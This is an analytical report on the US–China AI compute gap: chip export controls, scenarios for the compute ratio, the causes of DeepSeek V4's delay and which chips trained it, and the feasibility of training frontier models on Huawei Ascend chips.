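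Data centers that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they don't, they risk restrictions on their future chip purchases. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, as Stan reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

A second part of the rule targets smuggling. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk that chips will be passed on to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports.

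Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese companies rent a third of their compute. If that is right and the rule ended all rentals, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise by half, which would add about two months to the lag in the simplest model. The effect would be smaller if the US granted many licenses or Chinese companies found other chips.

### Doubts about enforcement

The rule's effect depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers. A chip may pass through several companies before it reaches a data center, and a Chinese customer can rent computing power through a front company that hides its owner. To make this harder, the rule is based on a customer's ultimate parent company and requires data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).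 Officials still have to catch false information.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* raised similar concerns before the rule, noting that enforcers can't track AI chips effectively at scale and that US allies often have looser controls. Senators have proposed requiring chip tracking.

Chips already in foreign data centers are another problem because there is no new export to license. The main threat against their owners is losing access to future chips, which should worry a large cloud company more than a small operator that doesn't plan to expand. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

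The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggests that politics can delay enforcement. US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but didn't restrict sales to Megaspeed until November 23, 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes months of delay despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

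### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, modeled two directions for US policy in December 2026. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Its current US-to-China ratio of six is therefore lower than Pilz and Khan's 11, which covers only installed chips. Adding rented chips to the Chinese side of Pilz and Khan's figure gives about seven, so the two estimates largely agree.

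In the first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large US cloud providers. In the second, his administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

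The ratio of US to Chinese compute could plausibly rise from six to 12. If Chinese companies lost a third of their compute because they could no longer rent chips, the ratio would rise to nine. It would reach 12 if US compute then grew by a third relative to the remaining Chinese compute, which is likely if smuggling and H200 sales also stopped.

By 2030, Chinese chip production matters about as much as US policy. The ratio is five under strict enforcement if China increases production quickly, and also five under deals with China if production grows slowly. Enforcement therefore makes the largest difference when China struggles to make its own chips.

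Epoch AI's HBM forecasts suggest that slow growth is more likely, at least through 2028. The forecasts are less certain for 2030, when Chinese memory makers may have expanded a great deal. Fast growth would probably require those memory makers to meet ambitious targets and Huawei to solve its packaging problems.

Rhodium Group thinks a mix of the two policies is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. Rhodium also thinks either policy requires the US to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals first. Otherwise, Chinese companies would have little reason to accept the conditions of an official deal.

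### Has the ratio risen or fallen since 2024?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found a ratio of about five by location for 2025, while Pilz and Khan found 11 for installed chips in late 2026. These estimates use different data and methods, so they don't show that the ratio doubled.

Data that measure the same thing each year mostly show the US pulling ahead. Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time, to just over 5% at the end of 2025. It also found that the share owned by the five largest US owners rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, though some of that gain may have come from other US companies. World compute tripled in 2025, so China had to triple its own to keep its share. That same year, it lost most of its legal supply from Nvidia.

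Huawei made 18% as many chips as Nvidia sold in 2025 and should make about 25% as many in 2026. But the combined computing power of Huawei's chips should fall from 5% to 4% of Nvidia's over the same period, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

New supply could push the ratio up further. The Institute for Progress (2025) projected that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if China got no chips through exports or smuggling. If the US started with ten times as much compute as China and tripled it in a year, that split would raise the ratio from ten to about 18. The real increase must have been smaller, since smuggling didn't stop and Chinese companies could rent chips for almost the whole year.

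No published series tracks rented and smuggled chips consistently from 2024 to 2026, but Chinese use of both probably grew as legal sales dwindled. That growth may have offset much of the decline in China's share of owned chips, which would fit the view of AI Futures Project and Epoch AI that the overall gap was holding roughly steady. The ratio of US to Chinese compute has clearly risen for chips that companies own, but the ratio for all the compute they can use has probably risen only slightly, if at all.

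## Why DeepSeek's successor models came late

After V3, DeepSeek took 16 months to release another newly pretrained model. The wait may be evidence that a shortage of chips slows development, since the company has about a 39th of the compute of an average leading US developer. Other possible causes include a failed switch to Huawei's chips, unstable training runs and a founder who wanted a better model before he released one.

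### From R1 to V4 and beyond

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It hoped to launch a successor, R2, that May, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), but it has never released a model with that name. The company's own release list, DeepSeek (2026), gives these dates for its main models:

| Date | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
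| December 26, 2024 | V3 | New base model |
| January 20, 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 |
| March 25, 2025 | V3-0324 | Update |
| May 28, 2025 | R1-0528 | Update |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | V3 with more training and an optional reasoning mode |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental version of V3.2 |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | Final version |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 preview | New base models, Pro and Flash |
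| August 13, 2026 | V4-Pro | Final version |
| September 10, 2026 | V4.1-Flash | New, larger Flash model |
| October 17, 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update |

DeepSeek released models throughout 2025, but it built all of them on V3. V3.1 could either answer directly or reason first, so DeepSeek had less need for a separate reasoning model. That may be why the R2 name disappeared.

DeepSeek's releases sped up in August 2026. Within about nine weeks, it released the final V4-Pro, an experimental version of V4-Flash that can process images, V4.1-Flash, and an update to V4.1-Flash. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Flash. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported DeepSeek's claim that the October update worked faster and gave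 shorter answers. The list's latest entry, from November 13, covers developer tools and doesn't include a new model.

### The failed R2 runs

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarizes an August 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Ascend after R1's success. Persistent technical problems kept the company from completing a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend only for inference, which is less demanding.

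The newspaper called these problems the main reason DeepSeek missed its May launch, according to a summary on the forum SemiWiki. It also reported that labeling the training data had taken longer than expected.

The account of the failed runs comes from three unnamed people. Many outlets repeated it without independently confirming it.

The retellings also differ on when officials stepped in. The Decoder puts it after R1's release in January, and SiliconANGLE puts it after the US banned exports of Nvidia's H20 in April. Training V3 took 2,048 chips about 57 days, so a run of that size starting in mid-April couldn't have finished in May. If officials acted only in April, R2 was probably late already, unless DeepSeek planned a much smaller run on top of V3's base model, as it had done for R1.

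SiliconANGLE also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was disappointed with R2's progress and wanted more time to improve it. This could mean that a training run had failed, or that DeepSeek had a working version by then but Liang didn't think it was good enough.

DeepSeek remained interested in Chinese chips. A week after these reports, it released V3.1, trained with an 8-bit number format that it said would suit the next generation of domestic chips. The Decoder pointed out that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no built-in support for 8-bit numbers of this kind.

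### V4's missed dates

On February 24, 2026, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's next model could come out as soon as the following week. The V4 preview appeared more than seven weeks after that. In late June, DeepSeek scheduled the final version for mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). It missed that date by about four weeks. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported DeepSeek's claim that the final V4-Pro was much better at working as an agent, so the company probably used some of the extra time for more post-training.

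Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster CCTV, presented the wait for the preview as a strategic choice. It said DeepSeek could have released new models faster but spent months reworking its software to get the best performance out of Ascend chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The account's state ties give it a reason to describe the delay this way, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

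Other reports support part of the explanation. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters wrote that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4 to tune the model's performance. DeepSeek also worked with Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). It is less clear that this work needed months. The analyst Ben Bajarin said in Virginia Business that AI coding tools were cutting the time for such work "from months to weeks".

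DeepSeek needed more chips to serve customers, so a shortage of compute may have been one reason it adapted V4 to Ascend. In June, it announced special prices for busy hours, which suggests limited capacity. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also expected to lower V4-Pro's price once Huawei produced more Ascend 950 chips.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes another difficulty, though it doesn't say that this delayed the release. The model's error sometimes jumped during training, and the jumps came back even after engineers returned to an earlier saved version. Engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the model's expert layers, which the routing step seemed to make worse.

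The engineers solved the problem by capping the extreme values and having the model choose experts using slightly older parameters. The second change slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so they used it only for a while after each jump. DeepSeek said it still doesn't fully understand why either change works.

V4 also needed a more complicated post-training process. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

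The US official quoted by Reuters in February said DeepSeek had already trained the model. If pretraining had finished by then, a lack of chips for pretraining can't explain the last two months before the preview. Post-training, testing and the work on Ascend are more likely causes.

### Which chips trained V4?

Press accounts conflict on whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek said it had, and Tom's Hardware also reported that it had. But according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it had used. DeepSeek did announce that it had adapted V4 for inference on Ascend, as eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reported. Some journalists may have confused running the model with training it.

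The main claims from people with direct knowledge or technical evidence are easier to reconcile:

| Who | Claim |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 can run on Ascend. The company named no training chips. |
| Huawei | Ascend chips did part of V4-Flash's training. |
| Senior US official | DeepSeek trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. |
| Will DePue, researcher | Both V4 models started their training on Blackwell chips. |

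DeepSeek's technical paper contains some weak clues that point to Nvidia. The company tested one of its main techniques on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the code it published was for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The paper also describes V4 generating answers for reinforcement learning on a "GPU cluster", whereas it calls Huawei's chips NPUs. However, engineers often use "GPU" loosely, and DeepSeek could have written separate software for Ascend.

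The US official told Reuters that the Blackwell chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Virginia Business reported that the official also predicted DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips and publicly claim to have trained on Huawei's. At the launch, only Huawei claimed that its chips had been used for any of the training.

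DePue published stronger evidence on November 12 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He is a former OpenAI employee, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026). His method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training, which leave faint traces in the finished model. These numbers depend on a starting value, called the seed, and on how a chip divides the work of generating them among its processor cores.

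DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. With that many combinations, the best match by chance should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The match for every Chinese model he linked to Blackwell was at least 49 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

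However, the traces show only which chips created the model's starting values. DePue says they support the conclusion that the same chips did the training, but don't prove it. A developer would have little reason to set up a model on one cluster and then do all the training on another, especially one with different software.

DeepSeek therefore probably trained both models mostly on Blackwell chips, though Ascend chips may have helped with V4-Flash. Huawei's claim would be consistent with this if Ascend chips had generated answers for reinforcement learning, where their weaker arithmetic matters less. Quartz (2026) noted that the exact split isn't known. According to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but hasn't said whether export bans covered them.

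### Was the delay due to a lack of compute?

DeepSeek's published figures make it possible to estimate how long V4 would have taken on the chips that trained V3. Pretraining takes about six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses on that token:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
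| Compute relative to V3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Pretraining time on 2,048 H800s | 54 days | 41 days | 160 days |

At the same efficiency, DeepSeek would have needed more than six months to pretrain both V4 models on its old cluster. That is a serious constraint, but it accounts for less than half of the 16 months between V3 and V4.

The chip shortage probably slowed the experiments before V4-Pro's final training run more than the run itself. DePue estimates that the run used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, or about 7% of the 35,000 B300 equivalents that Pilz and Khan think DeepSeek had in late 2026. However, DeepSeek may have had far fewer chips when the run began, and DePue's full range goes up to 6,000.

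The shortage may also have limited V4's size. V4-Pro's pretraining used three times as much compute as V3's. Compute for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year, which would mean more than eightfold growth over the 16 months between the two models. DeepSeek therefore released V4 late and still fell further behind the usual pace of scaling, at least in pretraining.

### Other explanations

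The failed switch to Ascend is the best-supported explanation for the delay in 2025. The sources are anonymous, but their account is specific, and the Nvidia traces in V4 fit the report that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. The switch was an indirect result of the chip shortage, because officials had more reason to promote domestic chips when the US restricted foreign ones.

It probably can't explain the whole delay, though. The V4 preview came out eight months after the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia, and V4-Pro's pretraining probably took only two to three of those months.

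DeepSeek may have spent much of the remaining time obtaining Blackwell chips, preparing data and testing V4's design. It first tried sparse attention in V3.2, then built it into V4 along with new ways of compressing text and connecting layers. Waiting for these methods was partly a choice, since a company under more commercial pressure might have released a larger V3 sooner.

Liang's reported dissatisfaction with R2 also suggests that he was willing to wait. DeepSeek could do so because it had a wealthy owner and depended little on revenue from its models.

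The evidence for staff problems is weaker. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek wanted to raise money so its researchers wouldn't leave for companies with higher valuations. That shows DeepSeek was worried about losing people, but not that departures delayed V4.

Data problems are a more plausible cause of the delay. V4 used more than twice as many training tokens as V3, and DeepSeek put particular effort into collecting long documents such as scientific papers. This work must have taken time, though nothing suggests that it delayed V4 more than the chips or the new design did.

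The failed Ascend runs probably delayed DeepSeek by several months in 2025. The company then chose to wait for a more ambitious design, and adapting it to Ascend may have added weeks or months in early 2026. A general lack of compute slowed each of these steps but was probably not the main reason for the delay.

### What a delay at one company shows

DeepSeek's competitors faced the same export controls, but according to Gordon, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all released strong open-weight models in 2026 before V4 appeared. They were short of compute too. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the services for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 were sometimes too busy to respond during testing, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also failed to answer many requests.

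The contrast with DeepSeek is smaller than it looks, because many of its competitors' releases were updates, like DeepSeek's own in 2025. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, and K2.7-Code, released just six weeks before K3, still used weights from the older generation. Moonshot therefore took about a year between generations, only four months less than DeepSeek took to go from V3 to V4.

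These competitors also seem to have relied on Nvidia. Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in K3 and of Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, in the newest Alibaba and Z.ai models it could read. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented others abroad. The comparison suggests that a company with limited compute can keep a steady pace if it stays on familiar hardware, and that DeepSeek lost time by trying to switch.

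US companies also delay models, but not always because they have trouble building them. Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview when it restricted access over concerns about misuse, whereas DeepSeek's delay meant that a better model did not yet exist.

DeepSeek may also hold back future models for safety. In December 2026 it published a framework that sets conditions for releasing new models and could restrict access to their weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

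DeepSeek's delay probably had little effect on China's overall lag, because Moonshot and others could take the lead while DeepSeek was working on V4. If officials had persuaded all the leading developers to train on Ascend in 2025, China as a whole might have fallen several months further behind.

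## Whether frontier models can be trained on Chinese chips

DeepSeek reportedly gave up on training R2 with Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, but other developers have since completed large training runs on Chinese hardware. The largest, for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, used about as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It is less clear how efficiently Chinese chips do this work, or whether China has enough of them to match the biggest American runs.

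### Why pretraining is harder than inference

A finished model can run on a fairly small group of chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a test with DeepSeek's R1 in which six groups of 16 Ascend chips processed users' prompts separately. If one group had failed, the other five could have kept working.

Pretraining runs a single calculation across thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. This cycle repeats for weeks, and the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole cluster.

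China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, measured how this problem grows with scale. Its engineers found that background tasks sometimes delayed the ordinary processors that hand work to the AI chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that keeping those tasks away from the training work raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and one of 50,000 would have a failure every 53 minutes. After each failure, engineers or automatic systems have to replace the faulty part and restart training from the last saved version of the model.

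A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without crashing, which may spoil the model before anyone notices. Meituan made its calculations exactly repeatable to catch such errors, as the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes for an earlier model.

Training also needs more memory and more software than inference. After a model makes a prediction, the training program works backward through every layer to calculate how each parameter should change. Engineers therefore need a second, often harder program for almost every operation, and the chips must store extra data for each parameter.

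### Measuring wasted time

Engineers measure these losses with model FLOPs utilization, the share of a cluster's theoretical speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic (FLOPs are floating-point operations). With about six training operations per token for each active parameter, the formula is:

utilization = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak speed per chip)

For example, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 300 billion operations to train on each token. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia B300s has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^18 operations per second. If it trains this model on 1.5 million tokens per second, it performs 4.5 × 10^17 useful operations per second, so its utilization is 20%. At 10% utilization, the same run would take twice as long.

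Training runs on Nvidia chips also fall far short of their peak throughput. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts utilization at 21% for pretraining on B300s when the run was going smoothly. The average was 18% because the cluster was slow to regain speed after restarts.

### How Ascend hardware compares with Nvidia's

Most of the documented runs used Huawei's Ascend 910 series. The 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, used a peak speed of about 353 trillion operations per second in calculating utilization, which appears to be the figure for one die. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation paper, gives the package's memory specifications. The B300's memory and group size below come from Nvidia's specifications:

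| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second | About 706 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Chips in one group with fast links | 384 | 72 |

A B300 is about 3.2 times as fast as a 910C at 16-bit arithmetic. Its advantage is larger in 8-bit training, because the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses. Epoch AI's ratio for the newer Ascend 950DT is higher, at 6.75, probably because Epoch AI compares the chips at lower precision.

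An Ascend chip can run at higher utilization than an Nvidia chip and still get less done. A 910C at 34% of its peak performs about 240 trillion useful operations per second, while a B300 at 21% performs about 470 trillion.

Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them with fast links. Its CloudMatrix384 system treats 384 chips as one "supernode". *SMC-AI* rates the 910's links as similar to those of Nvidia's H800, so they need not prevent a large training run. But Sun and colleagues note that connections between supernodes have roughly a tenth of the bandwidth of those inside one, so software has to keep most traffic inside each supernode.

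The 910C is also unbalanced. According to *TeleChat to Xing4*, it is good at multiplying large matrices but weaker at the smaller calculations between those multiplications and at moving data to and from memory. China Telecom therefore chose a model with 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%. Huawei's engineers used simulations to search about 10,000 designs for one that suited their chips. Both teams found good designs, but a developer that must fit its model to the hardware is less free to choose the design that learns best.

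### CANN and CUDA

Nvidia's CUDA platform gives programmers mature tools and a large collection of ready-made code. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, includes libraries of common operations, a compiler and software for communication between chips, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). A separate plug-in lets programs written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The same study found that popular software for serving models had only some of the features on Ascend that it has on Nvidia chips, and that the available features varied between versions.

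Developers often have to rewrite code for Chinese chips even when it already works on Nvidia's. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that was trained entirely on Ascend chips. Its engineers had to rebuild part of the attention code because it relied on a software package that didn't exist for Ascend. They also had to rebuild the fast routine for the model's experts.

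New model designs make the problem worse because engineers have had less time to optimize them for Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the 910C, found that the chips ran ordinary matrix multiplication well. But the backward step of V4's sparse attention took 17% of computing time, and the relevant arithmetic units were active for only about a tenth of that step because the chips spent most of it moving data and selecting tokens. Sparse attention saves a lot of arithmetic, but on Ascend part of that saving was lost until engineers improved the code.

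### Pretraining on Chinese chips

Huawei provided the first detailed evidence that its Ascend chips could pretrain a very large model. It trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilization, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with 4,000 chips.

Most of that gain came from three changes. The engineers reorganized communication so that less data crossed the slow links between machines. They saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results and temporarily moving others to ordinary computer memory. They predicted which experts would be busiest and spread them across chips. Huawei said the finished model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that some of the same changes raised utilization by 35% for a smaller model.

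Huawei can get help from its own chip designers, so outside developers provide a better test. On June 30, 2026, the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses about 48 billion of them per token. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that training ran on more than 50,000 chips.

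Meituan hasn't named the chipmaker. Many people think the chips were Ascend 910Cs, partly because Meituan's technical blog thanks the team behind Huawei's communication software, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). The blog also says pretraining took more than a month.

Meituan says on its *LongCat-2.0* model page that it pretrained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens without ever having to go back to an earlier version. That is impressive for a cluster of this size, since the training error of DeepSeek's V4 jumped repeatedly on hardware that was probably mostly Nvidia's.

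LongCat-2.0 was also fairly close to the leading American models of the time. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored below all the American models in Meituan's comparison.

The run's efficiency is less certain. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, cites a Chinese article that put utilization above 30%. But Meituan's other figures suggest that its chips did less useful work than this:

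1. Training a model with 48 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 1 × 10^25 operations.
2. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". Two million would mean 50,000 chips running for 40 days, which fits the reported length.
3. Each chip then averaged about 58 trillion useful operations per second.

That is 8% of a 910C's peak speed, or 17% if Meituan counted each die as a separate chip. By the same method, DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion operations per second each when pretraining V3, helped by 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate for LongCat-2.0 is rough because it leaves out some of the computation for long texts, and Meituan's total may include restarts and tests. Still, the run probably needed several times as many chip-days as it would have on H800s.

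China Telecom pretrained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, but did not disclose the chips' utilization. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the company released the model in early December as Xing4.1-Preview. The company had livestreamed the cluster's status for three days, which makes the hardware claim easier to believe. It is now training a model with more than a trillion parameters on Ascend.

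ByteDance has more compute than any other Chinese developer, so its use of Chinese chips could matter more than China Telecom's. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that the company has pretrained its open-weight Seed-OSS models on domestic hardware. ByteDance described this as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, which suggests it doesn't yet depend on domestic chips for its most ambitious training. The article doesn't give the number of chips or their utilization.

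Other documented runs are smaller. Shen's article on models trained on local chips, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026), includes Z.ai's image generator GLM-Image. Another image model, JuZhou 1.0, used 224 accelerators from Hygon, a competitor of Huawei, according to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). These projects show that several teams can train on Chinese chips, but they are weak evidence of how a cluster of 50,000 chips would behave.

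### Post-training DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

Post-training is an easier test because it starts with a working model and usually takes much less compute. Even so, V4-Pro is difficult to fit into memory because it has 1.6 trillion parameters. *SLAI T-Rex*, published in July 2026 by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how a team post-trained all of the model's parameters on Ascend 910Cs. In June, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, what was probably the same project used a cluster of 1,000 chips.

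The team started with public instructions for training V4-Pro on Ascend and got 11.67% utilization. Communication between chips took 52% of their active time. Each die has only 64 GB of memory, so the team had to split the model into many pieces, and the chips spent much of their time combining partial results or waiting for each other.

The engineers raised utilization to 34.22% in three main ways:

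- They split the attention layers across fewer chips, so that the chips had less data to exchange.
- They scheduled useful calculations for times when chips would otherwise have waited, and moved some training data to ordinary computer memory.
- They rewrote slow operations and merged many small ones. An AI agent called AuraKernel helped by writing new versions, testing them on the chips and keeping those that ran faster.

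The finished system was 2.93 times as efficient as the original. The training raised V4-Pro's average score on problems such as scheduling and transport planning from 70.2% to 77.3%.

However, this project didn't repeat V4's full post-training. It trained the model on specialist documents and then on about 10,000 example solutions, without reinforcement learning. *MindSpeed RL* (2025) describes a separate test of reinforcement learning by Huawei's engineers on 384 Ascend chips.

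The largest documented projects differ in both stage and scale:

| Model | Stage on Chinese chips | Parameters | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | All training | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% |
| LongCat-2.0 | All training | 1.6 trillion | Over 50,000, maker undisclosed | Reportedly over 30%, possibly much lower |
| Xing 4 | All training | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Not published |
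| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Additional post-training only | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | 34.2% |

### Nvidia still does most frontier pretraining

In mid-June 2026, Shen wrote that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. Feng (2026) similarly reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training. Shen's claim is no longer quite true, because Meituan released LongCat-2.0 less than two weeks after the article.

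It still describes most of China's leading developers, since there are signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai used Nvidia chips for recent models. If Ascend were equally good for pretraining, these companies would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them abroad.

Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese developers relying on domestic suppliers "may not develop as quickly and efficiently as their US counterparts". But he thought China would gain a complete AI supply chain in the long run.

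Supporters of Chinese chips reply that the software is improving quickly. The gains at Huawei and in Shenzhen came mostly from better code on existing hardware. In a test on 16 dies, Sun and colleagues cut the time per training step by about 30% compared with a standard PyTorch method. They also ran a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 chips, where communication for one of the main parallel methods took only 2.9% of the time.

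Developers are also sharing more of this work. Huawei released the code for pretraining and post-training its openPangu-2.0 model in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). In December, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve models on Ascend. Most such software had been built around CUDA, so Ascend's developers had to spend a lot of time adapting it, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). DeepSeek also improved its sparse attention code for the Ascend 950, reaching up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical speed on one operation, Yicai Global reported. That operation is for inference, so training may not benefit as much.

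AI agents could speed this up further. CUDA's advantage comes partly from years of work by expert programmers, and tools like AuraKernel can now do some of that work for Ascend. Citic Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects domestic chips to be able to support more large-scale training in 2027.

But utilization will become harder to improve. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its utilization because it started at under 12%. A developer already at 34% can't triple it, and even reaching 50% would make training less than 1.5 times as fast.

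### Whether a run works, and whether there are enough chips

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that a training run of about 10^25 operations can work on Chinese chips. Runs by Huawei and China Telecom make it unlikely that Meituan just got lucky. Larger runs are still untested, and the Ascend 950 may bring new problems because engineers have had little time with it. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen, April 2026) reported that systems built from the 950PR would ship in large numbers only in the second half of 2026.

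A frontier-sized run would need far more chips. Suppose it takes 5 × 10^26 operations, about 50 times as many as LongCat-2.0's pretraining, and the developer wants to finish in 90 days:

| Chip and efficiency | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at 30% utilization | 95,000 |
| Ascend 910C at 30% utilization | 300,000 |
| Ascend 910C at LongCat-2.0's estimated speed | 1.1 million |

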